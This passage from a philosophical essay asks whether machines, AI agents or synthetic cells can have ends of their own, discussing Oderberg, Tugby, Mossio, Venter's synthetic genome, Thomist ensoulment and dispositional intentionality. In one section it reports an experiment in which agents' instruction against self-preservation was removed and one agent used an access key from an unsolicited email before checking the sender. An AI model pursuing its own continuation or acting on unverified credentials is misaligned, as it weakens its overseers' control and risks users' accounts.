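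Some researchers give agents internal rewards, such as a reward for getting better at predicting their surroundings. Rafiee and Sutton regard this as progress because it leaves less of the agent's standard of success fixed in advance. They still conclude that no AI system is fully autonomous in the enactive sense, in which that standard arises from the agent's own organisation.

### Repairs, wages and spare parts

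A program that repairs its own files comes closer to Oderberg's definition. Suppose it keeps a clean copy of every file, along with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents. When a file no longer matches its checksum, the program replaces it with the clean copy. The program would also restore a virus that someone had hidden in the stored copy, but that alone doesn't show that it isn't looking after itself. A cell repairs one strand of its DNA by copying from the other, and it can copy a mutation in the same way. The repair mechanism alone therefore doesn't show why the cell acts for itself and the program doesn't.

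Oderberg thinks self-repair does nothing for the program because the program is an artefact, and artefacts have no ends of their own. That was the conclusion of the argument from substantial form, so immanent causation gives no separate reason to believe it. His remark that computers do everything for us isn't a separate reason either, because a process can serve more than one thing. A sheep's digestion serves both the sheep and the farmer who wants its wool. To show that self-repair does nothing for the program, Oderberg needs to show that nothing could be good for a program.

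In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) put the idea of an agent that pays its own way into practice by running six AI agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent was a language model with a long-term memory and access to messaging, online services and payments. Every call to the model used up some of a budget, and an agent with nothing left would count as dead. The starting balance was $600, and no agent earned enough to keep going, so the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays by an agent called sami.

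The agents do start much of their own activity. A timer wakes them, but they can change its interval, and over time they posted more unprompted messages. But most of that increase came after the researchers changed the agents' instructions. The software's default instructions had told the model that it had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. The researchers removed this and described the agent as artificial life living in the real world. Masumori and colleagues admit that they can't cleanly separate what emerged from what the new description caused. For Oderberg, this would be a very clear example of an end that people put into a machine.

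It is also hard to say what sami's earnings would maintain. It needn't matter that the payment passes through other people's hands, since an animal also has to go out and find its food. But sami runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, as does another of the agents, uro, and Anthropic keeps that model running for its customers whether or not sami has any money. What belongs to sami is mainly a set of files, some of which it rewrites, that the model reads at the start of each session. A plant that stops feeding itself dies and rots, but an agent that had run out of credit could presumably resume from its files once someone topped up the account.

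The agents seem to make mistakes in something like Oderberg's sense. One of them, liv, accepted an access key for an online service from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it, which looks much like a fish taking bait. The agents responded by recording how far to trust each of their contacts, and correcting mistakes is one of the things Oderberg wants biologists to look for. He could deny that this was a biological mistake on the grounds that liv had no well-being to threaten, but that conclusion would rest on his view of artefacts rather than on the test.

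Robots have an advantage over software here because it is easier to see where a robot begins and ends. According to the *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017), a robot that repairs itself needs the ability to modify itself and a supply of new parts. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) have the more ambitious aim of making machines that can grow by consuming other machines. But a robot that bolts on another robot's motor uses the motor as it is, whereas an animal breaks down its food and builds tissue from it. Oderberg doesn't mention this difference in his definition. On his view the robot fails because it is an artefact, and would still fail if it learned to make motors out of ore.

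### Does the water cycle flourish?

Tugby, a philosopher at Durham University, doubts that immanent powers can be defined so that all organisms have them and nothing else does. He likes Oderberg's general approach and thinks anyone who believes in real causal powers has good reason to believe in natural ends, but he has difficulty with the phrase "for its own sake".

In a 2008 paper, Oderberg explained the phrase by saying that a living thing acts to produce, conserve and repair its own proper functioning. He also accepted there that the stages of the water cycle have functions. Evaporation leads to condensation, condensation to rain, and rain to more evaporation. Tugby observes that these stages keep the cycle going, and that the cycle returns to its usual rhythm after a drought. If that counts as conserving and repairing its own functioning, the water cycle has immanent powers too.

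Oderberg answered in 2008 that the water cycle has no purpose of its own and doesn't flourish, because nothing is good for evaporation. The distinction between organisms and the water cycle then depends entirely on flourishing, and Tugby argues that this leads to a dilemma. If we can only understand flourishing by already knowing what an organism is, then the definition of an organism is circular. If we can understand it independently, we need to explain why the water cycle isn't flourishing when all its stages are working.

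Tugby considers several solutions. One is to say that organisms, unlike other things, ought to do what is good for them. On a theory by the metaphysician E. J. Lowe, a bee ought to fly because of the kind of thing it is, even if it is stuck in the hive. But on the same theory a lump of salt ought to dissolve in water, so the theory doesn't set organisms apart. Defining the good as what is useful has a similar problem, since evaporation is useful to the water cycle. Defining it by the capacity to suffer leaves out plants.

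Tugby thinks the most promising option is to say that staying alive has a basic value for the organism, which makes moral demands on us. Most people feel that they shouldn't stop a horse from eating grass, and nobody feels that way about a rock. But we could then no longer work out what an organism is from biology alone, because we would need moral judgement to recognise this value. Tugby doesn't endorse the idea. He suggests that if it fails, we can accept that the boundary between organisms and other things is blurred. Organisms would have similar but not identical powers, and a sophisticated robot might have powers quite like theirs, though perhaps not similar enough to make it an organism.

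Oderberg's 2025 paper doesn't mention Tugby, but it suggests a possible reply. Oderberg says that rivers and continents don't make mistakes, and presumably the water cycle doesn't either. But he defines a mistake as a threat to an organism's ability to get on, which is very close to defining it by flourishing, so anyone who thinks the water cycle can do well or badly could call a drought one of its malfunctions. Oderberg could also accept that flourishing has no further definition, as his argument about the demon suggests. This would be reasonable, since every theory takes something as basic, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who thinks a self-repairing robot is doing well when its repairs succeed.

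### Functions as contributions to self-maintenance

Some secular philosophers of biology also start from the fact that living things maintain themselves, but try to do without a basic notion of flourishing. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, begin with simpler things such as a candle flame. The heat of the flame vaporises the wax, draws in oxygen and keeps the temperature high enough for burning to continue. The flame therefore helps maintain the conditions it needs to exist. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno call this kind of circular dependence "closure".

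Closure gives a natural meaning to two claims that otherwise sound mysterious. The first is that burning continues because of what it does, since its effects keep it going. The second is that a flame has to behave in certain ways, since otherwise it would go out. Neither claim requires a designer or a substantial form, or depends on how the flame began.

A flame has no parts with functions, however, because everything in it contributes to a single pattern. For Mossio and colleagues, a part has a function only if three conditions hold:

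1. The part helps to maintain the organisation of the system.
2. That organisation helps to produce and maintain the part.
3. The system produces different structures, which help to maintain it in different ways.

A heart meets all three conditions. It circulates the blood that keeps the body alive, the body builds and nourishes it, and the body also makes lungs and kidneys, which do other jobs. A heart that stops pumping properly no longer helps maintain the body, but the body still produces it, so it counts as dysfunctional. Oxygen also helps keep the body alive, but the body doesn't make it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful rather than functional.

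Philosophers often call this arrangement closure of constraints. A constraint is a structure that channels a process, as a cell's membrane controls which substances get in and out. A system is closed in this sense when its constraints depend on one another to continue existing. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) defines an autonomous system as one that regenerates its own constraints while matter and energy flow through it.

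The water cycle is also awkward for this theory, because clouds, rain and rivers are different things that help to produce one another. A defender can answer that they are stages the water passes through, not structures that channel it. That answer works for clouds and rain, but a riverbed does channel the water that carved it, so the organisational account may also have to accept a blurred boundary.

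### A cell and a data centre

A cell's membrane keeps the right substances concentrated enough to react. DNA is a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement. Some of those proteins control the reactions that supply material for the membrane and for new DNA. The cell produces all of these structures, and each helps maintain the others.

A data centre also has many parts with different jobs. Fans stop the chips from overheating, batteries take over when the power fails, and cables carry data between machines. But these parts don't make one another. When a fan breaks, a technician replaces it with one from a factory. The fan helps to keep the data centre running, but the data centre doesn't produce the fan, so it fails the second condition. Adding more parts wouldn't change that, because even a flame contains many different chemicals. A language model running in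 the data centre fails it too, because it depends on the chips that store its weights but nothing it calculates rebuilds them.

Mossio and colleagues deal only with living things and leave artefacts for later work. López-Díaz and Gershenson, following the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson, contrast organisms with tools. Tools typically get their functions from people, whereas an organism's parts have theirs because they help maintain the system that lets them keep working. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't regard this difference alone as enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

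The data centre may be part of a larger system that maintains itself, but that system would be the company that owns it, including its staff. The company sells computing time and spends some of the income on new fans, so the fans are there partly because they keep the chips running. Closure requires this sort of loop. Mossio and colleagues seem open to loops that run through society, since they allow that holding up glasses might be a secondary function of the nose. So a fan may well have a function in the company.

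### What kind of machine would qualify?

To have functions of this kind, a machine would have to produce its own working parts. One example would be an automatic factory that refines ore, makes its own chips and furnaces, and repairs its own roof. All of its structures would wear out, and each would depend on the others for its replacement. The factory could still take in ore and sunlight, as a plant takes in minerals and light.

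A machine wouldn't have to make every part from scratch to count as maintaining itself. Human beings can't make vitamin C and have to get it from food, but we still count as maintaining ourselves. A robot that takes whole motors from other machines relies much more on outside help, but it is hard to say how much help is too much.

Rafiee and Sutton ask what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest it could mean maintaining its battery, its hardware or its learned skills. A robot could learn to keep its battery charged because engineers reward it for doing so. If they rewarded it for draining the battery, it could learn that instead, and would then stop running. The imaginary factory has a standard that doesn't depend on any reward. Whatever its control software aims at, the factory will soon cease to exist if it doesn't replace its worn parts.

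That wouldn't necessarily make the factory an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish autonomy from agency, which they say begins when a self-maintaining system anticipates possible futures and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. The factory might maintain itself without anticipating anything. The OpenLife agents, by contrast, plan and change strategy but don't produce the machinery they run on, so Masumori and colleagues claim neither closure nor autopoiesis, the term in theoretical biology for a system's production of itself.

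Oderberg and the organisational theorists would also disagree about the factory. On Mossio and colleagues' account, its parts would have functions, because only its present organisation matters, not who designed it. Oderberg would have to deny this as long as the factory was an artefact. He could instead say that it had become a living thing, but his definition gives no way to tell when this happened, since the factory would look the same either way.

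## Can something made by people have a nature, or even a soul?

Oderberg calls computers artefacts, by which he means man-made objects with no intrinsic teleology. But a thing can be man-made and still have ends of its own. Thomists accept that people have produced many substances, so they can't deny that a machine has its own ends simply because people made it.

### Water, bread and Styrofoam

A chemist can make water by igniting hydrogen and oxygen with a spark, but the gases combine because they tend to do so when they are hot enough. Feser (2011), in *Reply to Torley and Cudworth*, explains that the water isn't an artefact, because the parts of an artefact have no tendency of their own to work together as a whole, and somebody has to impose the arrangement on them.

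Feser was answering Vincent Torley, a defender of intelligent design, who had offered corn as an artefact with built-in ends. Corn doesn't grow in the wild, and people bred it from a grass called teosinte. Feser replied that the farmers drew out tendencies the teosinte already had, as the first dog breeders did with wolves, whereas Tarzan's vines had no tendency to serve as a hammock and he imposed that use on them.

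Aquinas usually treats artificial forms as accidental, but in a question of the *Summa Theologiae* on the Eucharist he allows that art can produce something with a substantial form. On his view, art can't give such a form by its own power, but it can use natural causes that do. His example is bread, which gets its form from the fire the baker uses to bake the flour and water. He adds that art can produce frogs and snakes, which reflects the medieval belief that some animals come from rotting matter. Elsewhere he says that if alchemists ever made real gold, they could honestly sell it as gold.

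Stump extends the idea to Styrofoam, which exists only because people manufacture it, and Feser cites her with approval. Styrofoam is a less convincing example than water. Its plastic may well be a new substance, but most of its volume is trapped gas, and it is light and insulates because of how the plastic surrounds the bubbles. Styrofoam therefore seems to be an arrangement of materials, like a brick house. A Thomist could say that the plastic has a substantial form but the foam doesn't.

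Feser also lists human infants among the things that are in some sense man-made. In vitro fertilisation is a stronger example, because an embryologist puts egg and sperm together in a dish, decides when to do it, and may choose which embryo goes into the womb. None of this gives the embryo its tendency to grow into an adult. The Catholic Church objects to the procedure, but it regards the children as persons like any others. So even close technical control over how a thing begins, including a choice among candidates, doesn't make it an artefact.

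These examples weaken an old argument against Aristotle. Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, observed that glass from a volcano and glass from a furnace are identical. Baertschi (2015), in *The metaphysical lessons of synthetic biology and neuroscience*, takes Boyle to have shown that a thing's properties don't depend on whether nature or people produced it, and that Aristotelians were wrong to divide the natural from the artificial. But Feser agrees with Boyle about glass. He thinks even furnace glass has a substantial form, so the example refutes only Aristotelians who classify things by their origin.

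Boyle also posed a more serious challenge by holding that the only kind of change in nature is the movement of particles. If he was right, a chemist who makes water only rearranges particles, and a vine is as much an arrangement as a hammock is. Feser replies that atomism wouldn't abolish substantial forms, because the atoms themselves would still have them. That may preserve the distinction, but the vine would still be only an arrangement of atoms, and Feser needs other arguments to show that atomism is false.

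A computer does badly on Feser's test, because silicon and copper show no tendency to become one on their own. Training a network also differs from breeding corn, although in both cases people select from what they are given. Breeders were limited to what teosinte could become, whereas engineers usually start a network from random weights, and the same starting weights can be trained to identify birds or translate Welsh. A network's design makes some things easier for it to learn than others, but the random weights don't tend towards either task in the way that an embryo tends towards adulthood.

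### A cell with a synthetic genome

Synthetic biology produces harder cases, because its products are alive and engineers choose much of what goes into them. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute in Maryland announced a bacterium that ran on a genome made from laboratory chemicals. According to The Tablet, the research had taken more than a decade and cost about $40 million. The team read the roughly one million bases, or chemical letters, in the DNA of a bacterium called *Mycoplasma mycoides*. They edited the sequence on a computer, deleting a few unwanted genes and adding "watermarks" that would identify the genome as synthetic. They then joined short pieces of manufactured DNA into longer and longer ones, using living yeast cells for much of the joining.

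Kaebnick (2010), in *Is the Synthetic Cell about Life?*, describes the final step, in which the team replaced the genome of a cell from a related species, *Mycoplasma capricolum*, with the finished one. The recipient cell supplied nearly everything except the DNA, including the membrane, the ribosomes that build proteins, and the enzymes that first read the new genome.

As the cell grew, it made new proteins from the synthetic instructions. Each division splits the old proteins between two daughter cells, so after thirty divisions a descendant has on average about a billionth of the original stock, which in a cell this small probably means none. But the new material could be made only because the borrowed cell was already working.

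In 2016 the institute reported a smaller cell with 473 genes and about 531,000 base pairs, compared with 901 genes and 1.08 million base pairs in the earlier version. The researchers had worked out which genes the bacterium could lose while still growing at a reasonable rate. This cell too depended on a living recipient. The researchers chose to include 149 genes whose functions they didn't know, much as a breeder keeps a useful trait without understanding it.

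Scientific American's *Now ain't that special?* presents the 2010 cell as a new form of life made from man-made parts, and describes the work as partly an attempt to settle the old debate over whether life is more than the sum of its parts. But the article also says the new genes went into the "cored out remains" of another bacterium, which were not man-made.

Baertschi reports more cautious views. Critics complained that the genome was essentially a copy of a natural one and needed an existing cell. Clyde Hutchison, a team member, answered that "synthetic" only meant chemically synthesised, not newly designed. *L'Osservatore Romano*, the Vatican's newspaper, commented that the team had merely replaced one of life's motors, because DNA serves life and isn't life itself. Craig Venter and his colleague Daniel Gibson agreed that they hadn't created life from scratch and said they had transformed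 existing life into new life. Baertschi proposes a stricter standard, under which biologists would create life only if they began with non-living materials that didn't come from an organism.

The experiment can't settle the debate about parts and wholes, because a materialist and a Thomist would both have predicted a dividing cell. Both expect matter organised like *M. mycoides* to behave like *M. mycoides*, though the Thomist expects this because the matter would have the form of *M. mycoides*. The newspaper's talk of motors is an odd choice for a Thomist, since it treats the organism as a machine with replaceable components. A Thomist would more naturally say that one living substance gave way to another when the matter of the *M. capricolum* cell lost its old form and took on a new one.

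### Designed organisms

Coyne (2019), in *The Ethics and Ontology of Synthetic Biology*, tries to say what sort of thing such a cell is. He calls intrinsic ends "immanent" and imposed ends "transcendent", with no religious meaning intended.

Coyne finds immanent ends in metabolism, following the twentieth-century philosopher Hans Jonas. An organism keeps its form by constantly replacing its matter, and it needs new matter from its surroundings to do so. That need gives it a reason to seek some things and avoid others. A car also takes in fuel, but the fuel never becomes part of the car, and the car is complete when the engine is off. A thermostat responds to a room's temperature without needing anything from the room.

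On this account, a synthetic organism lies between an organism and a machine. Coyne separates top-down methods, which put selected genetic material into existing cells, from bottom-up methods, which would build a whole cell from ingredients such as proteins. He described bottom-up methods as not yet feasible. An organism made top-down metabolises and behaves purposively, but its designers have decided much of how it does so. He places it near the far end of a scale that already includes farm animals and genetically modified organisms. A cell built from the bottom up would be further along, although it might still mutate, age, and become something its designer never intended.

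Coyne concludes that synthetic organisms differ in kind from both machines and natural organisms, but only in degree from genetically modified ones. These claims are hard to reconcile. If having some designed ends makes an organism different in kind from one with none, then a spaniel differs in kind from a wolf, because breeders partly designed the spaniel. If a spaniel is just an unusual natural organism, it isn't clear why a bacterium with a synthetic genome should be classed differently.

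A Thomist would also object to the scale itself, because a thing either has a substantial form or doesn't, regardless of how much of it people designed. In the comments under Feser's 2014 essay, a reader asks whether *E. coli* bacteria modified to produce insulin are a different substance, since nobody has to keep redoing them the way Tarzan has to keep retying his vines. Another reader answers that they are still *E. coli* with a new feature. On that view, the bacterium keeps its intrinsic ends, and supplying insulin to diabetics is an imposed end.

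Coyne is right that the designers' choices and a synthetic cell's own ends are much harder to separate than the hammock and the vine, which tends to be easy to miss in this answer. Tarzan's knots don't affect how the vine feeds itself, but a synthetic genome affects almost everything the cell does to stay alive. A Thomist can reply that human choices and natural ends are also hard to separate in corn, whose kernels stay on the cob because that suited farmers.

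Oderberg's definition implies that the Venter Institute's cells are alive, since they feed, grow and divide for their own good, but not that the institute discovered how to produce life. He calls the power that defines living things brute in the title of an earlier chapter, *Synthetic Life and the Bruteness of Immanent Causation*, meaning that nothing simpler explains it. His argument about the all-knowing demon supports the same claim. The recipient cell already had this power, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone could produce it by assembling chemicals.

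A cell built entirely from chemicals would therefore be a better test. Aristotelians hold that nothing becomes actual unless something already actual brings it about, so if none of the ingredients is alive, something else has to account for the cell's life. Chik (2025), in *What 'has life potentially'?*, explains this difficulty as it applies to the origin of life in the universe. She suggests that the cosmos may have begun as one or more large substances that already contained the potential for living things.

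*Aristotelian-Thomistic Contribution to the Contemporary Studies on Biological Life and Its Origin* quotes a blunter view, that lifeless things can't cause living ones if they have no immanent causation, singly or in combination. But it also describes several ways around the problem. Feser, for example, says that whatever is in an effect must be in its total cause in some way, though not necessarily in the same way. The total cause can include many things acting together. In a laboratory it would include a living chemist, so an artificial cell may be easier for an Aristotelian to explain than the first natural one.

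Aquinas thought that the heavenly bodies, acting on rotting matter, were enough to generate simple animals, whereas only a human being could generate a human being. He was wrong about the biology, but his view shows that he didn't think his principles ruled out life without living parents.

These writers still regard the boundary between the living and the lifeless as real. In Modern Age (2023), Carroll insists that it matters whether a machine is alive, and rejects the idea of the world as a single "great spectrum of matter". A Thomist can accept this boundary and still believe that people might one day make something alive.

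### Could God ensoul a machine?

For Aristotle and Aquinas, a soul is the substantial form of a living body. Grass has a soul, which gives it the powers to feed, grow and reproduce. A dog's soul adds sensation and appetite, and a human soul adds intellect and will. If the bacterium with the synthetic genome is alive, it has a soul too, so the idea of an engineered organism with a soul is coherent.

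Aquinas thinks that the souls of plants and animals arise from matter. All of their powers work through bodily organs, so natural causes produce both the right kind of body and its soul, and the soul dies with the body. He argues that the intellect, unlike sight or digestion, has no organ, so a rational soul can't arise from matter and God creates each one directly. In his embryology, the embryo first has a soul like a plant's and then one like an animal's. Once the body is ready, God gives it a rational soul that takes over all the functions of the earlier ones.

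This suggests that engineers could do what parents do, preparing a body to which God gives a soul. Alan Turing argued along these lines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in reply to the objection that machines can't think because God has given immortal souls only to men and women. Turing thought this objection put a strange limit on an almighty God, who could surely give a soul to an elephant, perhaps along with a mutation that improved its brain. He thought the same could be true of a machine. People who built thinking machines would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates", and would no more usurp God's power than parents do. Turing admitted that theological arguments didn't impress him much, and he offered this one to show that the objection fails on its own terms.

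In vitro fertilisation makes Turing's comparison with parents stronger than it was in 1950. A Thomist believes that God gives rational souls to embryos that technicians create in a dish, so being made by technicians can't be what rules out a soul. The dispute is about whether a computer could be suitable matter for one.

Aristotle mocked stories in which any soul could enter any body, comparing them to the idea that carpentry could clothe itself in flutes. He thought a soul has to use its own body, as an art has to use its own tools. Aquinas argued that a rational soul needs a body with sense organs, because human beings aren't born with knowledge and have to gather it through the senses. The body needs the sense of touch above all, which he regarded as the foundation of the other senses. Turing's elephant has such a body, but a rack of servers doesn't. A robot with pressure sensors can register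 pressure, but that isn't the same as feeling it, and a Thomist will say that only an animal feels.

A defender of ensouled machines can answer that God doesn't need matter that is already suitable. According to Genesis, he formed a man from dust, which is no better suited to thinking than silicon. But on Feser's account of such creation, the matter loses its old form and takes on a new one. So if God gave a soul to the matter of a computer, the computer would cease to exist and a living animal would take its place.

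Aristotle argues that if an axe were a natural body, being an axe would be its soul, and without that soul it would be an axe only in name. But he concludes that an axe has no soul, because only a natural body with its own source of movement and rest can have one.

The Thomist reply is about more than the word "machine". Most people would still call the creature a computer if it looked like a server and answered questions, but the change of form would make its chips organs, like eyes, and its ends would come from its own nature rather than from its engineers. The reply therefore shows that if God ensouled what engineers had built, the result wouldn't be a machine with intrinsic ends, and that nobody could get the same result by building a better machine. It doesn't show that God couldn't do this.

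A spirit might also be present in a machine without being its soul. Aquinas believed that angels could take on bodies and move them, but he denied that they lived or sensed in those bodies, because an angel moves the body from outside and isn't its form. A spirit that operated a computer this way would be like a pilot in a ship, which Descartes said the human soul is not. The computer would still be an artefact, and no new person would exist.

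Tugby approaches living machines without appealing to God. He doesn't think that natural ends require substantial forms, and he holds that a theory of organisms doesn't have to explain how they got their powers. He argues that it would be too hasty to require every organism to be a product of natural selection, since somebody may one day design living things. For the same reason, he warns against ruling out living AI agents. On his view, such an agent could be alive and still be what its engineers built.

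The Vatican's recent documents on AI are mainly about what existing systems do. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, says that body and soul form a single nature in human beings, and treats intelligence as belonging to the whole embodied person. It says that AI performs sophisticated tasks but does not think, and describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical similarly denies that statistical adaptation amounts to inner growth. A Catholic could accept all of this and still believe that God can give a soul to something engineers have made, but would find it hard to believe that today's systems are acquiring souls as they improve.

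### What would count as evidence?

If someone claimed that God had given a soul to a particular server, talking to the server wouldn't show whether the claim was true, because an ordinary server with the same weights would give the same answers.

Thomists don't rely on conversation in the human case either. A newborn can't reason, yet they hold that she has a rational soul because she is a human being. They know she is human from her parents and from what babies normally grow up to do. A server has no parents of its kind and no normal adult form. Origin doesn't make a thing what it is, but it is often good evidence of what it is, and we wouldn't have that evidence for the first ensouled machine.

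More basic signs of life would be easier to look for. Aquinas holds that a rational soul also gives its body the powers to feed, grow and sense. Coyne would presumably ask whether the thing had a metabolism, so that what it took in became part of it. If a server still just drew current, wore out and needed a technician to repair it, that would be good evidence that it wasn't alive. Under Aquinas's condition that a body must be suited to its soul, the server also couldn't have a soul with all the right powers and merely lack the organs to use them. A blind person lacks working eyes but has a body that is otherwise alive, whereas the server would have no organs for any of the powers of life.

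If the server began to feed itself and heal, there would be good reason to call it alive, but that wouldn't show that it had a rational soul, since plants also feed and heal. The remaining evidence for a rational soul would be what the server said and did. A Thomist might then treat it much as he would treat a talking animal from another planet, whose parents and development were also unknown to him. But if every word the server spoke still followed from calculations that its engineers could check, he would have a reason for doubt that he lacked with the alien.

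## Do the natural powers of hardware supply the ends of a computation?

Even if a computer as a whole has no end of its own, Thomists believe that the silicon and copper in it have ends, just as phosphorus tends towards flame. A computation might then get its end from the powers of the materials that carry it out, without anyone imposing it. Some philosophers who are not committed to Thomism have also argued that every physical power is directed at something, much as a thought is.

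### Thoughts and powers

Salt is soluble in water even if it never leaves the packet. Philosophers call solubility a power or disposition, and dissolving its manifestation. The power is directed at dissolving even if the salt never dissolves, much as a child's thought can be directed at the Tooth Fairy, which does not exist.

In 1874 the philosopher Franz Brentano proposed that this kind of directedness, or intentionality, distinguishes the mental from the physical. C. B. Martin and K. Pfeifer argued in 1986 that the usual definitions of intentionality also fit physical dispositions, and concluded that the definitions must be wrong. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, accepted the definitions and concluded instead that they describe dispositions in general, whether mental or physical. George Molnar defended a similar view in 2003 under the name "physical intentionality".

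Martin and Pfeifer had collected five marks of intentionality, which Place traces to their sources:

- *Inexistence* (Brentano). The object of a thought need not exist, and a fragile glass need never break.
- *Possible falsity* (Roderick Chisholm). Someone can believe that it will rain when it won't. Similarly, acid may be able to turn a strip of paper red although the strip never turns red.
- *Referential opacity* (Gottlob Frege and W. V. Quine). Andrew may believe that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* without believing that Mary Ann Evans did, although they are the same person.
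- *Directedness* (Brentano, and later Searle). A thought is about something, and solubility is a power to do something in particular.
- *Indeterminacy* (Elizabeth Anscombe). I can mean to put a book on the table without meaning to put it on any particular spot. Salt can dissolve in water without having a power that singles out one glass of water.

Place thinks that powers share inexistence, directedness and indeterminacy with thoughts. He considers possible falsity too narrow to be interesting, and he attributes referential opacity to sentences that report what someone said or might say. Molnar claims that powers have all the classic marks of intentionality, including opacity. He thinks minds differ from salt because their intentionality involves consciousness and representation.

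Molnar's example of opacity in a power doesn't seem to work. Acid can turn litmus paper red, and red is the colour of post boxes, but Molnar said it doesn't follow that acid can turn the paper the colour of post boxes. The philosopher Alexander Bird replied that it does follow if "the colour of post boxes" means the colour they actually have. It seems not to follow only because we imagine someone repainting the boxes, and acid has no power to make the paper match whatever colour they are painted.

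### Does a falling rock aim at the road?

In *Intentionality and the physical*, Mumford (1999) objects that physical intentionality suggests panpsychism, the view that everything has something like a mind, whereas a lump of sugar surely doesn't strive to dissolve. He thinks that a functionalist account, which describes dispositions by their causal roles, has the same advantages without suggesting panpsychism. Bird adds that directedness is clear enough in agents, who have a concept of what they want and a plan for getting it, but ill-defined in anything else. A falling rock, for example, is directed at the road below, but nobody thinks this makes it intentional.

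Molnar could answer that his critics beg the question by assuming that only minds can be directed at anything. Oderberg (2017), in *Finality revived*, agrees, but thinks that defenders of physical intentionality still have to explain directedness without metaphors such as aiming. He proposes "specific indifference", which means that a power has a specific range of possible manifestations but is indifferent to the circumstances within that range. Salt dissolves in certain liquids and never grows leaves in them, but its solubility is the same whether the water is in a glass or a bucket. The rock's mass and the Earth's gravity explain why it falls. Whether it falls towards a road or a stream is one of the circumstances to which its power is indifferent, so the power isn't directed at either.

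Oderberg also thinks that the comparison with thoughts has misled both sides. Some powers are bound to manifest, since everyone who is mortal dies and a sample of uranium-238 loses on average half its atoms in 4.5 billion years. So it isn't essential to a power that its manifestation may never occur. Nor is it essential to a thought that its content may be false, since nobody can know something false. A thought is also the exercise of a power, whereas solubility is a power that may go unexercised. Oderberg concludes that thoughts and powers are alike only in having finality, the old name for being directed toward an end.

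This removes the threat of panpsychism, but it may also weaken the word "end". A sceptic can accept that salt has a limited range of effects and explain its dissolving by the way water molecules pull its ions apart. Oderberg would answer that those molecules have limited ranges of effects too, and that without some such order nothing would cause one thing rather than another. He tentatively identifies this order with a higher-order property that belongs to the essence of salt and governs how its ordinary properties operate. Tugby objects that such a property still has to refer to a dissolving that may never happen, which was the original puzzle. Oderberg replies that directedness isn't a relation to anything and is just part of how salt works. This reply is consistent, but it requires accepting the directedness as basic.

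Philosophers still disagree about whether dispositions have the marks of intentionality. *Why the Mark of the Dispositional is not the Mark of the Intentional* (2020) argues that they lack these marks once we understand the marks in terms of conscious experience, while *A Defense of Physical Intentionality* (2022) defends the opposing view that dispositions have them.

Koons moves more directly from powers to ends. He says that a thing with the power to produce an effect E in circumstances C already has the change from C to E as one of its natural functions. He also derives a standard of correctness from this, by which a substance is supposed to produce E in C if its nature includes that power.

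If Koons is right, the materials in a chip have many intrinsic ends. But his standard applies to substances, and on the Thomist view a transistor isn't a substance. A transistor is an electrical switch, usually made of silicon with small amounts of other elements added. When it burns out, the damaged silicon still conducts or resists current as silicon in that condition does, so the material hasn't failed by Koons's standard. The transistor has failed only as a switch, and the standard for a switch comes from the people who wanted one.

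### One gate, two computations

People usually take a high voltage in the AND gate described earlier to mean 1, or "true". They could just as well take high to mean 0 and low to mean 1.

| First input | Second input | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High | Low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
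| High | High | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. If high means 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. The device is physically the same on both readings, so it has the same powers and, if Oderberg and Koons are right, the same ends.

The voltages do rule out some computations. There are sixteen possible functions from two inputs to one output when each can be only 0 or 1. We can choose separately for each of the three wires whether high means 0 or 1, which gives eight labellings. Under every labelling, one row of the table has a different output from the other three. The eight labellings therefore yield eight functions, and "exclusive or", which outputs two 0s and two 1s, isn't among them. The physics excludes half of the sixteen functions but doesn't determine which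 of the other eight the hardware computes.

Logical functions also differ from natural powers in that they aren't tied to a particular physical process. Oderberg points out that salt can dissolve only when water breaks its ionic bonds, and never in the way that sugar dissolves. Silicon's power to conduct is likewise tied to a particular process, but a device can compute AND with transistors, water valves or Tinkertoys.

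### Searle's conclusion

Searle concludes from cases like this that computation is observer-relative. In Preston's account, the argument starts by defining computation in terms of assigning 0s and 1s. These are symbols, and being a symbol isn't a physical property like mass or charge. People can only assign a computation to something, so nobody could discover that it is a computer by nature. In a summary quoted by a reader under Feser's 2017 blog post, Searle says the claim that the brain is a digital computer isn't even false, because it has no clear sense.

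Searle also thinks that people could assign some computation to anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* asks what a rock lacks that a genuine computer has. The simple mapping account, which *Computation in Context* (2024) describes, makes this hard to answer. On this account, a physical system carries out a computation if we can group its physical states into types and match those types with the states of a computational model, so that changes in the system mirror changes in the model. A rock warming in the sun passes through many states, and with enough effort, someone could match them with the steps of a calculation.

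A stricter theory can exclude the rock. *Computational Implementation* (2016) requires a system to move reliably between computational states in accordance with the model's instructions, and a rock that happened to pass through a suitable series of states wouldn't meet that requirement. But the requirement doesn't determine whether the gate computes AND or OR, since the gate is equally reliable on both readings.

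White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, thinks that Searle has mistaken a feature of explanations for a feature of the things explained. Explanations, like reports of belief, can be referentially opaque, so replacing one true description of a thing with another may spoil an explanation. White argues that this doesn't make the descriptions relative to an observer. He may well be right, and the gate may really be both an AND gate and an OR gate. If so, its materials can't have AND in particular as their end, because OR is an equally true description of them.

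### Plus and quus

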